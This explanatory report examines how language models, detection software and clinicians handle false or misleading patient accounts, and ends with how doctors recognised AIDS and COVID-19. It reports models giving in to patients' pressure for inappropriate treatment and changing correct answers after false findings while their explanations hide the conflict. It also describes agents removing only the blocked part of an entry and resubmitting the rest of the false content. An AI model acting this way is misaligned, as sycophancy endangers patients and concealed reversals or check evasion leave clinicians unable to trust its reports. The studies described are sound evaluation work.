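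The lack of a comparison with physicians matters more. Bond and DePaulo found that people who judge honesty from a conversation are right only slightly more often than chance, so a doctor who interviewed the same simulated patients by text might also have diagnosed meningitis. The results show that these LLMs are vulnerable to false histories, but not that they are more vulnerable than doctors.

### Do simulated patients lie the way people do?

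Simulated patients may also fail to reproduce the fragmented and inconsistent way real patients behave, according to *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from private consultations at a Chinese internet hospital. Schmidgall and colleagues had already found that their trained psychiatric interviewer's advantage shrank when psychiatrists, rather than an LLM, played the patients.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated and real people directly. The researchers told 17 LLMs to answer questionnaires as psychiatric patients, usually giving them only the condition and its severity. One of the questionnaires, the PHQ-9, asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered someone, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Two people with the same total can have different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while another feels worthless and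 can't concentrate.

The patients simulated by the LLMs rarely showed such differences. At totals between 15 and 24, they reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47% to 62% for real people with the same totals. Across the questionnaires, real respondents with a given total varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients.

The researchers also used a study in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured to get a tuition reduction they were not entitled to. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, these students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. LLMs playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. The human liars therefore answered more like real patients than the LLMs did.

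The LLMs also exaggerated more than people did when told to lie. The students who feigned an injury did not report higher totals than the genuine patients, but 15 of the 17 LLMs reported higher totals and chose "extremely" more often when playing a feigner than when playing a patient. The human comparison is imprecise because there were only 39 feigners, but the difference between people and models is large.

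MedDialBench avoids part of this problem because it gave its patients a list of specific facts for each case. In *The Average Patient*, giving an LLM a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. But an LLM wrote or improvised MedDialBench's false stories, and the headache and sore neck in the second case are textbook signs of meningitis. A person who wants an opioid might invent one symptom instead of three, or describe something that fits no disease. The 22-point loss could therefore be larger or smaller than the loss that real people's lies would cause.

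### A patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis

*Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of patient behaviour that make consultations harder: contradicting oneself, stating inaccurate facts, diagnosing oneself and resisting care. Its benchmark, CPB-Bench, labels these behaviours in individual patient statements, and several may occur in the same conversation. MedDialBench varies them separately, so it is easier to tell which one caused an error.

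Self-diagnosis can mislead an AI even if the patient reports every symptom truthfully. Suppose a man with chest pain believes he has acid reflux. He mentions that the pain began on the stairs, but mostly talks about last night's heavy meal. A model that gives his opinion too much weight may also diagnose reflux.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with what the user says or wants "sycophancy". *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training models on human raters' preferences may encourage it, because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

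Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured how a patient's false belief affects LLMs' diagnoses and other clinical judgements. They took 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had an LLM choose the most misleading of the three wrong answers to each. A simulated patient then talked to each model being tested for three rounds, either neutrally or as someone convinced of that wrong answer. The convinced patient left nothing out, but emphasised whatever fitted the belief and played down the rest.

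The researchers also gave the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering. The table shows results for four of the six models and for o1-mini doing the whole task alone.

| Model that talked to the patient | Neutral patient | Convinced patient | Convinced patient, o1-mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
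| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | |

With a convinced patient, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing among four options. It gave the patient's preferred answer in 81% of its wrong responses, which is about 61% of all consultations. With neutral patients, it was wrong in only 36% of consultations. The patient's belief must therefore have changed its answer from right to wrong in at least a quarter of consultations.

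This pattern is less conclusive for the strongest models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the patient's preferred answer in 47% of its errors. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the 33% they would expect if the model picked at random among three wrong answers. But they chose the most tempting wrong answer as the patient's preference, and a model might pick that answer more than a third of the time without any encouragement. The seven-point fall in Gemini's accuracy is better evidence that the patient influenced it.

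Simple instructions helped little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points, but telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered it in four of the six models, by up to seven points.

Zuo and colleagues recommend their design, in which one LLM interviews the patient and another makes the diagnosis, but their results suggest that splitting the work was not what helped. When o1-mini did both jobs, it scored 85.1% with convinced patients, higher than any two-model combination. The combinations probably improved on the weaker models because o1-mini is better at diagnosis, and they may have lost accuracy because another model conducted the interview.

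o1-mini lost only two points to the convinced patient. In MedDialBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model with extended reasoning switched on, and it lost the most to fabrication. One model in each experiment is thin evidence, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Careful reasoning can give true facts their proper weight after a patient has played them down. It can't restore the truth when the patient has replaced it.

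Zuo's convinced patients stated a belief and also described their symptoms in a slanted way. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) separates the two. The patient first presents the symptoms, then repeats a belief over the next three turns, with one of five levels of belief. If the patient adds nothing else, a change of diagnosis can only be a reaction to the belief.

Answers to real patients' questions show signs of the same problem. Physicians reviewing LLM responses for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when someone asked about an assumed diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the models discussed it without first asking about other symptoms. They also examined ten responses in which GPT-5 corrected a false assumption. In three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the rest of the response still answered the question as asked.

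### Challenging an answer

A patient may also object after the model has given its opinion. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the timing matters. The researchers asked five open-weight LLMs (models that anyone can download and run) 500 medical questions, each paired with a plausible false claim that a physician had checked. The user made the claim either in the first message or as an objection after the model had answered correctly. The researchers also varied the user's stated profession and evidence, running 1.2 million trials in all.

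The models accepted the false claim in 2.5% of trials when the user made it in the first message, and in 7.0% when the user raised it as an objection. They accepted 9.0% of objections from users who said they were physicians, compared with 5.1% from laypeople. Including the correct answer in the model's instructions only lowered the acceptance rate for objections from 7.8% to 6.3%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of these failures. *When Helpfulness Backfires* also reports that LLMs comply with medically illogical requests even when they have the knowledge to spot the flaw.

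Citing invented guidelines in the first message raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%, but citing them in a later objection lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. One possible explanation is that the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the user's claim and sources when these came after the first answer. Ping and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

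These rates are much lower than the losses in MedDialBench, and the two experiments test different things. Ping's users made false claims about medicine, such as what causes a disease, and a model can compare those with what it learned in training. It can't check a patient's claims about his own body that way. Training can teach a model that haloperidol sometimes causes fever and rigidity, but not whether a particular patient takes it.

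The models also accepted a larger share of false claims about how common a disease is or who is at risk (16.6%) than about symptoms and diagnosis (5.5%). The experiment tested factual questions and a single objection, so it doesn't show how often a patient could talk a model out of a diagnosis over a long consultation.

### Pressing for a treatment

Peng and colleagues tested how a model responds when a patient pressures it for longer, but they studied treatment decisions, not diagnosis. In their simulations, an LLM playing the patient asked for something that medical guidelines advise against: an opioid for recent back pain, antibiotics for a probably viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for an ordinary migraine. The patient kept asking for ten exchanges and never accepted a refusal. The researchers gave the model playing the doctor the relevant guidelines and told it to be empathetic but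 follow them.

The 19 models, run in October 2025, gave in at rates from 0% to 100%. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time and six more than half the time. Newer and larger models were not consistently better at refusing. The patients got the scan in 44% of encounters, the antibiotics in 38% and the opioid in 27%. Frightened pleas, stories about friends, blunt demands, confident assertions and references to supposed research all worked about equally well.

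Two practising clinicians read 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the software's classification of which models had given in. No doctors faced the same patients, but Peng and colleagues note that patient pressure also leads human clinicians to order unnecessary care.

Two models never gave in, so a model can resist this kind of pressure. But the patients in this experiment told the truth about their symptoms, and the guidelines clearly applied to them. A man who wants an opioid could instead falsely claim to have kidney stone pain, for which a doctor might reasonably prescribe one. A model that followed the guidelines perfectly could then give him the drug without being sycophantic.

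### False statements in hospital notes

A patient's false statement can also reach an AI through a staff member's notes. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave LLMs material that contained a medical falsehood and recorded whether the models accepted it. The falsehoods came from social media, from short cases that physicians had validated, and from real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one altered note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, which several models treated as ordinary medical advice.

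The study covers 20 models according to its abstract, reprinted in Medical Brief's *AI medical diagnoses may include fake health info*, although Mount Sinai's own account mentions nine. When the researchers added no persuasive wording, the models accepted 31.7% of the false statements. They accepted 46.1% of those in hospital notes, 8.9% of those from social media and, the totals imply, about 5% of those in the short cases.

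Adding that everyone believes a false claim cut the models' acceptance of it to 11.9%, while attributing the claim to an expert raised acceptance slightly, to 34.6%. The weakest models accepted more than 60% of false statements, and GPT-4o accepted about 10%.

The false statements in Omar's study were bad advice, which a model could in principle recognise from its medical training. A false history would be harder to recognise. If a patient invents a penicillin allergy and a nurse records it, the entry looks the same as a real one. The study didn't test invented histories, but its results give little reason to expect that a model would question one in a hospital note.

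## Can software tell that a patient's report is false?

Software that judges patients by their words, voice or movements is not accurate enough to decide who is lying. In an ordinary clinic, most of the people it flagged would be telling the truth. Comparing a patient's claims with records and test results is more promising, but in recent experiments LLMs often repeated a false statement despite having access to evidence against it.

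Suppose a man with chest pain says he takes no medicines, but his pharmacy has a record of dispensing a blood thinner to him. One program could analyse his wording, his face or the pauses before his answers to estimate how likely he is to be lying. That probably wouldn't work if he had forgotten the medicine, because he wouldn't be trying to deceive anyone. Another program could search his pharmacy records, which would work whether he had lied or forgotten.

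### Detecting lies from words, voice and face

Researchers usually build a lie detector by collecting true and false statements, converting them into numbers such as word counts, and training a classifier to separate them. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 such models that used text. Their average accuracy was 74.4% on equal numbers of truths and lies, compared with 54% for the untrained people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. *Deception detection with machine learning*, a review that also covers speech, faces and gaze, lists many scores of about 70% to 74%.

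LLMs have not improved on this. In the analysis by Loconte and colleagues, LLMs did slightly worse than simple statistical models. Smaller language models did 3.5 percentage points better than the simple models, probably because researchers had trained many of them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so newer LLMs might do better, though *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found no notable gain from using larger models. The LLMs' verdicts also depended partly on the prompt. With a simple prompt, they tended to label statements as true, but smaller LLMs leaned towards "deceptive" when asked to reason step by step.

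Even 74% may be too high. Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements that researchers could verify. The most widely reused collection combines genuine reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid workers on Mechanical Turk, so a model could score well by learning how writing from the two sites differs. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a separate dataset, and some models dropped to chance when tested on a different kind of lie.

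*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier work in which lie-detection accuracy was barely above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% for real trials. Researchers often infer who lied in a trial from the court's decision, so a model trained on those labels may learn to predict which witnesses courts believe.

### Volunteers who pretend to be ill

A few studies have tested machine learning on feigned symptoms. In *The Detection of Malingering* (2018), Monaro, Toncini and colleagues asked depressed patients and healthy volunteers to answer yes-or-no questions with a computer mouse. Half the healthy volunteers pretended to be depressed. Some questions combined two facts, such as whether the person was often sad and was sitting on a chair, because a liar has to check each part against the invented story.

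Monaro and colleagues trained several programs on 60 people, using their mouse movements and the number of symptoms they reported, and tested the programs on another 27. The most accurate program classified 26 of the 27 correctly (96%). But all the liars were healthy, and all the patients were taking medication. The patients also took longer to answer than either the honest or the lying volunteers, so the programs may have detected depression or its treatment as much as dishonesty. The experiment included no depressed patients who exaggerated. The researchers call their results inconclusive because they didn't compare the software with clinicians.

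*Diagnosis of Pain Deception Using Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2* (Chung, Nam and colleagues, 2024) did include people who were both ill and exaggerating. Half of the 96 participants had chronic back pain. A researcher coached 46 of them, some with back pain and some without, to exaggerate or invent it. Software then analysed everyone's answers to a 567-question personality test and was 72.4% accurate on people it had not trained on. The published figures fit a test group of 29, in which the software identified nine of 13 deceivers and wrongly flagged four of 16 honest participants. In a group this small, one different result would change these rates noticeably.

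Pace, Orrù and colleagues (2019), in *Malingering Detection of Cognitive Impairment With the b Test*, used an even smaller sample, with 21 patients, 21 honest healthy people and 21 healthy people told to fake mild cognitive impairment.

In all three studies, the people who lied had been told to. Someone who wants compensation has more to gain from lying, may have prepared for months and may also have a real illness. Chung and colleagues excluded anyone involved in a lawsuit or insurance claim, the group most likely to face such a test.

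*Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* reports that the SIMS, a symptom validity test that involves no AI, performed much worse on real forensic cases than on instructed liars. In the experiment, it flagged all the instructed liars and 17% of the comparison group, a likelihood ratio of about 5.9. In the forensic cases, it flagged 77% of suspected malingerers and 51% of psychiatric patients diagnosed before their imprisonment, a ratio of only 1.5. Some suspects may have been honest, which would make the test look worse than it is. Even so, a failed test is weak evidence of feigning if half of genuinely ill people also fail it.

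### How many honest patients would a detector flag?

Even a detector that performed as well in a clinic as in a laboratory would wrongly flag many patients, because most patients are honest. At the estimated rate of about 5% for ordinary clinics, 50 of every 1,000 patients would be feigning. If a detector caught 80% of feigners (its sensitivity) and cleared 90% of honest patients (its specificity), it would flag 40 of the 50 feigners and 95 of the 950 honest patients. About 70% of the 135 people flagged would be telling the truth.

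The table applies the same calculation to published results. The review *Detection of Feigned Impairment of the Shoulder Due to External Incentives* reports 86% sensitivity and 84% specificity for a system that assesses whiplash claims. It also cautions that such systems detect signs associated with pain, not a person's intentions. The text-based detector from *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* caught 81% of lies, but its other published figures imply that it recognized only 53% of true statements as true.

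| Detector | Feigners flagged (of 50) | Honest patients flagged (of 950) | Share of flagged patients who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| Whiplash system | 43 | 152 | 78% |
| Back pain software | 35 | 238 | 87% |
| Text-based lie detector | 40 | 447 | 92% |
| SIMS, real forensic cases | 39 | 485 | 93% |

The result depends heavily on how common feigning is. Some estimates suggest that half of people in legal settings feign. At that rate, the detector in the worked example would flag 400 feigners and 50 honest people out of 1,000, so only 11% of its flags would be wrong. In the ordinary clinic, half of its flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 4% of honest patients.

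A flag still raises the probability of feigning, from 5% to 30% in the worked example. That could justify checking a pharmacy record or asking another question, but it is a poor reason to refuse treatment.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake*, built an LLM interviewer that updates a suspicion score between 0 and 1 as it questions a simulated psychiatric patient. If the score passes a threshold, the interviewer asks probing questions to check whether the story is consistent. It graded illness severity correctly in 76% of cases, compared with 50% for a version that asked fixed questions. The fixed version also lacked the reasoning step and couldn't adapt its questions, so the suspicion score may not explain the difference.

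The researchers also compared the score with five-point ratings from people trained in psychology or psychiatry, who read short excerpts. When the researchers sorted these ratings into "reliable" and "unreliable", the score ranked an unreliable excerpt above a reliable one 94.5% of the time. But its correlation with the original ratings was only 0.29. Both results measure how well the score matches the raters' suspicions. Since the researchers had scripted the patients, they could have reported how often the score identified the ones who were lying.

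### Opioid risk scores

American clinicians already use software that affects how much they trust patients who report pain. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, analyses state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 US programmes that run such databases have adopted it. NarxCare's overdose risk score runs from 0 to 999. According to *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, the score reflects a patient's use of opioids, sedatives and stimulants, the doses, any overlapping prescriptions, and the number of prescribers and pharmacies.

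None of these inputs shows whether a patient is in pain. A woman with severe arthritis who moves to another city will have a new doctor and a new pharmacy, and so will someone who is collecting opioids to sell.

In KFF Health News's *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, Elizabeth Amirault recalled reporting severe pain at an Indiana hospital in 2022, while waiting for an MRI scan before a hip replacement. She said a nurse practitioner replied, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." The newsletter article *Fighting Addiction or Denying Care?* summarises a *Wired* investigation in which several patients said doctors had refused them care or dropped them because of mistakenly high scores. These accounts show how a score can be used against a patient, but not how often this happens.

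Bamboo Health replies that NarxCare assists clinicians and doesn't make prescribing decisions. It says the software isn't meant to label or stigmatise patients, and that its report is one piece of information among others, including the patient's history. Patients who think they were wrongly refused a drug can complain to the state's prescription programme or medical board. That leaves responsibility with the clinician, but in Amirault's account the clinician gave the score as the reason.

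The published evidence for these scores is limited. Bamboo Health (2021) announced that a government-funded, peer-reviewed study had compared Narx Scores with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use and found them effective for initial screening. Agreement with that questionnaire would show that the scores identify risky drug use, but not that people with high scores are inventing their pain.

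*A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* notes that researchers have validated few of the systems that estimate overdose risk. Because NarxCare's algorithm is proprietary, *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* relies on an approximation built from the company's documentation, using two other sets of patient data. A different score, from the medical records company Epic, flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients (about 8%) who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

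Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when a listener gives someone's word less weight because of prejudice. A clinician who dismisses a report of pain because of a score gives the patient's word less weight, but a random error in the score isn't prejudice. The term would fit better if some groups got higher scores for reasons unrelated to drug misuse, and clinicians believed those patients less as a result. When asked about bias, Bamboo Health points out that its analysis uses government-managed data. But accurate data can still produce an unfair score, for example if the algorithm treats having several doctors as a warning sign in people whose illnesses require it.

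### Checking a claim step by step

The prescription database can also help a clinician check a specific statement. If a patient reports having had no opioids this year but the database lists a prescription from March, the clinician can ask about it, whereas a high risk score gives the patient nothing specific to explain. The patient may have forgotten the prescription or never collected the tablets.

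Software could make such checks routinely. For the man with chest pain, it would need to:

1. Split his account into separate claims, such as "I take no medicines" and "I've never had heart trouble".
2. Look for evidence on each claim that doesn't come from him, such as a pharmacy record, an old ECG or a blood test.
3. Confirm that the evidence concerns the right person, date and part of the body.
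4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unchecked.
5. Show the clinician both versions of any contradicted claim, with their sources, so that someone can ask him about it.

No record or test can confirm how much something hurts, so many claims will stay unchecked. The absence of a problem from a patient's record is also weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it. HealthDay's *Primary Care Clinicians Frequently Do Not Document Opioid Misuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 87% of primary care clinicians had recognised opioid misuse in their patients during the past year, but only 61% had documented it. The obstacle they named most often was fear of stigmatising the patient.

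### Misleading documents in radiology

No study described here tested this whole procedure on false statements by patients. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested six LLM agents, which are models that can use software tools and write to a record system. The agents completed documentation tasks in 48 invented scenarios, such as preparing notes for a meeting about a cancer patient. For 43 of them, the researchers also made a version in which one document contained a plausible false or misleading statement. In one, a transfer letter gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung, although the radiology department's report gave the correct side.

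Without extra safeguards, the agents made at least one serious error in 15% of the ordinary versions and 25% of the misleading ones. They opened the altered document in 83% of the misleading versions, and did so equally often whether or not a serious error followed. Of the written statements with serious errors, 58% cited the altered document. The agents had usually read the false statement but failed to recognise it as doubtful.

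The researchers then added two checks that ran before an agent could write anything to the record. Fixed rules confirmed, for example, that a cited document existed and was current, and another LLM compared each proposed entry with the available documents. Across both versions of the scenarios, the rate of serious errors fell from 19.4% to 16.7% with the rules alone, a difference small enough to be chance, and to 13.2% with the LLM added. Even with both checks, 17% of the misleading versions ended in a serious error.

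About two thirds of the entries that the checks blocked were harmless. These false alarms did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, because the agents could revise an entry and try again. A false alarm about an entry therefore does much less harm than one about a patient, which could leave the patient without pain relief. But agents sometimes removed only the blocked part of an entry and resubmitted the rest of the false information.

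These results apply only indirectly to false histories. Only nine of the 43 misleading statements were unsupported claims by a patient, another practice or a ward. Most of the others were outdated, misplaced or contradictory details in medical documents. Eminovic and colleagues also wrote the scenarios themselves, so the error rates don't predict those in a hospital.

### Changing a correct answer without recording the conflict

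Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested whether a false finding could make an agent change a correct answer. Four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images. Each then received a false finding, either from an image analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table includes only questions the model answered correctly the first time.

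| Model | Switched to the wrong answer after the tool's finding | Switched after the radiologist's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The two columns are an imperfect comparison of trust in machines and trust in doctors, because the model always received the radiologist's sentence but received the tool's finding only if it used the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't use the tool for seven of its 15 questions, and the researchers counted those seven as correct.

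When the models switched to a wrong answer, their explanations almost never mentioned that the new claim conflicted with the image or with their earlier answer. In ten of the 11 combinations of model and test condition that produced such errors, none of the explanations did, and in the other, two of 13 explanations did. Opus 5 first described a diaphragm (the muscle under the lungs) as having its normal dome shape. After the false claim, it said the same diaphragm had lost that shape, in agreement with the radiologist.

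Telling the models to check automated findings against the image appeared to reduce errors in three of the four models, though with so few cases the improvement could be chance. Their explanations still didn't mention the conflict, so a doctor who read only the final explanation wouldn't know that the model had changed its answer. Software could avoid this by saving the first answer and displaying any change.

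This was a pilot study in which another LLM classified the explanations without human checks, and none of the false claims came from a patient. It still shows that an LLM can receive contrary evidence and produce an explanation that hides the disagreement.

### When the record repeats the mistake

Cross-checking also fails when the record only repeats the patient's false account, and AI-written notes could spread such errors. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), researchers used an LLM to add a diagnosis absent from the record to hospital notes, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. Other LLMs then summarised the patient's stay. The main model carried the added diagnosis into its summary in 25% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it does not. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the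 difference.

The summaries almost always presented the diagnosis as a possibility and rarely as confirmed, but it could still affect care. A clinician reviewed 24 of the inserted diagnoses and judged that the record did not support 14 of them. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

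Liu and colleagues inserted diagnoses, not false statements by patients, but a false history could spread in the same way. To avoid counting copies as separate evidence, software would have to trace each entry to the person or test it first came from, and hospital notes often don't contain that information.

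## How do doctors recognise a case that fits nothing they know?

A patient's account can be accurate and complete and still match no disease the doctor knows. Doctors usually notice this when something they expected doesn't happen, such as improvement after a standard treatment. One such case rarely proves that a new disease exists. In Los Angeles in 1981 and in Wuhan in 2019, doctors became convinced only when they found several patients with the same unexplained illness.

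### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

| | Example | What recognising it requires |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual form of a common disease (an atypical presentation) | An older woman with diabetes has a heart attack but feels only nausea and breathlessness | Knowing how much the disease varies, and ordering an ECG and troponin test even though she has no chest pain |
| A rare but documented disease | A young man has repeated attacks of stomach pain from acute porphyria, an inherited disorder in which the body builds up chemicals it normally turns into blood pigment | Having heard of the disease or looking it up, then ordering a specific urine test |
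| A combination of known diseases that nobody has recorded | In early 1981, several previously healthy young men in New York each have a rare pneumonia and a rare cancer | Confirming each disease separately, and asking whether something else caused both |
| A disease that nobody has described | Patients in Wuhan develop COVID-19 in December 2019 | Ruling out known causes, finding other patients with the same illness and looking for what they share |

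A doctor often can't tell at first whether an unfamiliar case is new to medicine. The New York patients had two diseases that were both in the textbooks, but the combination turned out to be a sign of AIDS, which nobody had yet described.

### When the first diagnosis stops fitting

The team treating the man with chest pain looked for a cause other than coronary disease after hearing a heart murmur. A doctor who had already settled on a heart attack might have assumed that the murmur was old and harmless, an error called premature closure. It often results from anchoring, which means changing a first impression too little when new facts arrive.

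The first impression may still have been reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 1,000 patients with repeated stomach pain, 990 have irritable bowel syndrome, a common disorder, and 10 have porphyria. A doctor who always diagnoses irritable bowel syndrome is right 99% of the time.

Now suppose treatment helps 80% of the patients with irritable bowel syndrome and none of those with porphyria. That leaves 208 patients who don't improve, and 10 of them (about 5%) have porphyria. If urine turns dark in half of patients with porphyria and 2% of the others, whether or not treatment worked, about nine of the 208 will have dark urine, and five of those nine will have porphyria. Porphyria is now the more likely diagnosis for a patient with dark urine, so the doctor should no longer stick with irritable bowel syndrome, even though it was the right diagnosis to start with.

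This calculation requires the doctor to think of porphyria. Nobody knows the likelihood ratios for an undescribed disease, so the doctor can only notice that the findings would be surprising under every diagnosis on the list. Suppose the findings occur in one in 1,000 patients with disease A and one in 10,000 with disease B. They favour A over B by ten to one, but neither disease fits well, so choosing A would mean choosing the best of a bad lot.

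Surprising findings also happen by chance. A hospital that treats 50,000 patients a year should expect about 50 one-in-a-thousand cases, nearly all of them caused by known diseases. A doctor who suspects something new therefore has good reason to look for a second patient with the same findings.

### Five men with pneumonia in Los Angeles

In early 1981, Michael Gottlieb, an immunologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked a trainee to find a patient whose case would help him teach immunology. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA in the Time of AIDS*, the trainee heard about a previously healthy 31-year-old gay man with weight loss, unexplained fevers and thrush (a yeast infection). The man then developed *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that doctors had seen almost only in people with badly weakened immune systems.

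Gottlieb told Healio's *HIV/AIDS* (2006) that he had seen one case in all his training. A new laboratory test showed that the man had very few CD4 cells, which coordinate the body's defences against infection. Gottlieb still thought a known disease might explain this, perhaps a slowly developing leukaemia.

More patients changed Gottlieb's mind, although accounts differ on how he found them. UCLA Health says a rheumatologist told him about two similar men and other doctors later referred two more. Gottlieb told Healio that local doctors referred three patients. He then asked Wayne Shandera, a US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) officer in Los Angeles, whether he had heard of anything unusual. Within days, Shandera found a fifth patient in a Santa Monica hospital. Finding another case so quickly suggested to Gottlieb that the illness would not be rare.

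CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (5 June 1981) described five young gay men treated at three hospitals. Two had died. The men didn't know each other and had no known contacts in common. One had been treated three years earlier for Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that can weaken the immune system and might have explained his pneumonia, but the post-mortem found no trace of the cancer.

All five men also had signs of infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can temporarily disturb the immune system. The report did not conclude that this virus was the cause, because nobody had published the necessary comparison between healthy gay men with and without it. The illness could also have weakened the men's immune systems and let the virus flare up. The report proposed only that some "common exposure" might have damaged their immunity.

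### Unusual requests for a drug

CDC already had evidence from other cities. Pentamidine, a drug for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, had no US licence, so doctors had to request it from CDC. *In Memoriam* (Schultz and Bloch, 2016) describes how Sandy Ford, the technician who handled the requests, noticed an increase in early 1981. She was used to requests for children, but many of these were for adult men.

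One New York doctor asked Ford for a second course of treatment because the first hadn't worked, which had never happened before. Two weeks later, another doctor told her about five men with both *Pneumocystis* pneumonia and Kaposi sarcoma, a rare cancer. Ford had no medical training, but she saw that something was wrong and told her supervisor.

Her records were useful because CDC knew what normal requests looked like. Curran and Jaffe, in *AIDS*, explain that an earlier review of pentamidine requests had linked the pneumonia almost entirely to cancer and other known causes of weak immunity. Some of the new requests were for patients with no such cause. A doctor could recognise one of these cases as odd, but only someone who handled requests from across the country could see that there were others.

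### What comparing patients revealed

CDC next needed a rule for which patients to count. It told Haverkos to write one, and he recalls that his chief suggested studying the spring's case reports and the pentamidine files (Haverkos, 2016). The rule included patients under 60 with Kaposi sarcoma, and patients with certain life-threatening infections, if laboratory evidence confirmed the diagnosis. It excluded anyone with a known illness or treatment that could explain their weak immunity.

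By the end of 1981, doctors had reported 159 cases, according to Curran and Jaffe. About half of the patients had only Kaposi sarcoma, 40% had only the pneumonia and 10% had both. The overlap suggested that damaged immunity had caused both diseases. The strict rule made it easier to see that the epidemic was real, but it missed milder illness, such as the swollen lymph nodes that New York doctors were seeing in gay men.

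Comparing patients also misled people. The two men the rheumatologist mentioned came from a practice that served the gay community, so doctors were finding cases among gay men partly because they had looked there. By spring, Gottlieb and his colleagues were calling the illness "gay-related immune deficiency". But *An Outbreak of Community-Acquired Pneumocystis Carinii Pneumonia* (Masur, Michelis and colleagues, 1981) described 11 cases from 1979 to 1981, and seven of the patients were drug users. In 1982, doctors reported the disease in women, infants, blood transfusion recipients and people with haemophilia.

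These wider comparisons corrected doctors' understanding of the disease. Investigators found that 40 of 90 gay men with the disease, in ten cities, were linked by sexual contact. Together with the cases spread by blood, these links suggested that the disease was infectious. In March 1983, US health agencies published advice on preventing it, two months before French researchers described the virus now called HIV. Curran and Jaffe, who both worked on the CDC's response, judge that the advice was essentially correct.

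### A family with the same lung scans

On 26 December 2019, an elderly couple with fever, coughing and tiredness went to a hospital in Wuhan. In Xinhua's *Doctor recalls first brush with alien pathogen in late December*, Zhang Jixian, who ran the hospital's respiratory department, says that the couple seemed to have flu or ordinary pneumonia, but their CT scans looked different. Zhang had investigated suspected cases of SARS, a deadly coronavirus disease, in 2003, and she insisted on scanning the couple's son too. He felt well and thought the hospital wanted his money, but his lungs had the same abnormalities.

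Zhang reasoned that three relatives were unlikely to have the same disease at once unless it was infectious. If 2% of people had such scans for unrelated reasons (an invented figure), the chance of finding them in all three would be 0.02³, or one in 125,000. That makes coincidence unlikely, but relatives share a home, so something like fumes could still have affected all three. Then on 27 December a worker from the Huanan seafood market arrived with fever, a cough and similar scans, which made a cause inside the family's home less likely.

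Flu tests on all four patients were negative. Zhang isolated them, told staff to take precautions and reported a viral disease that was probably infectious. Three more patients with similar scans arrived over the next two days. On 29 December, ten experts reviewed the seven cases. The hospital had also learned of two similar patients elsewhere, and that day it alerted the city and provincial health authorities.

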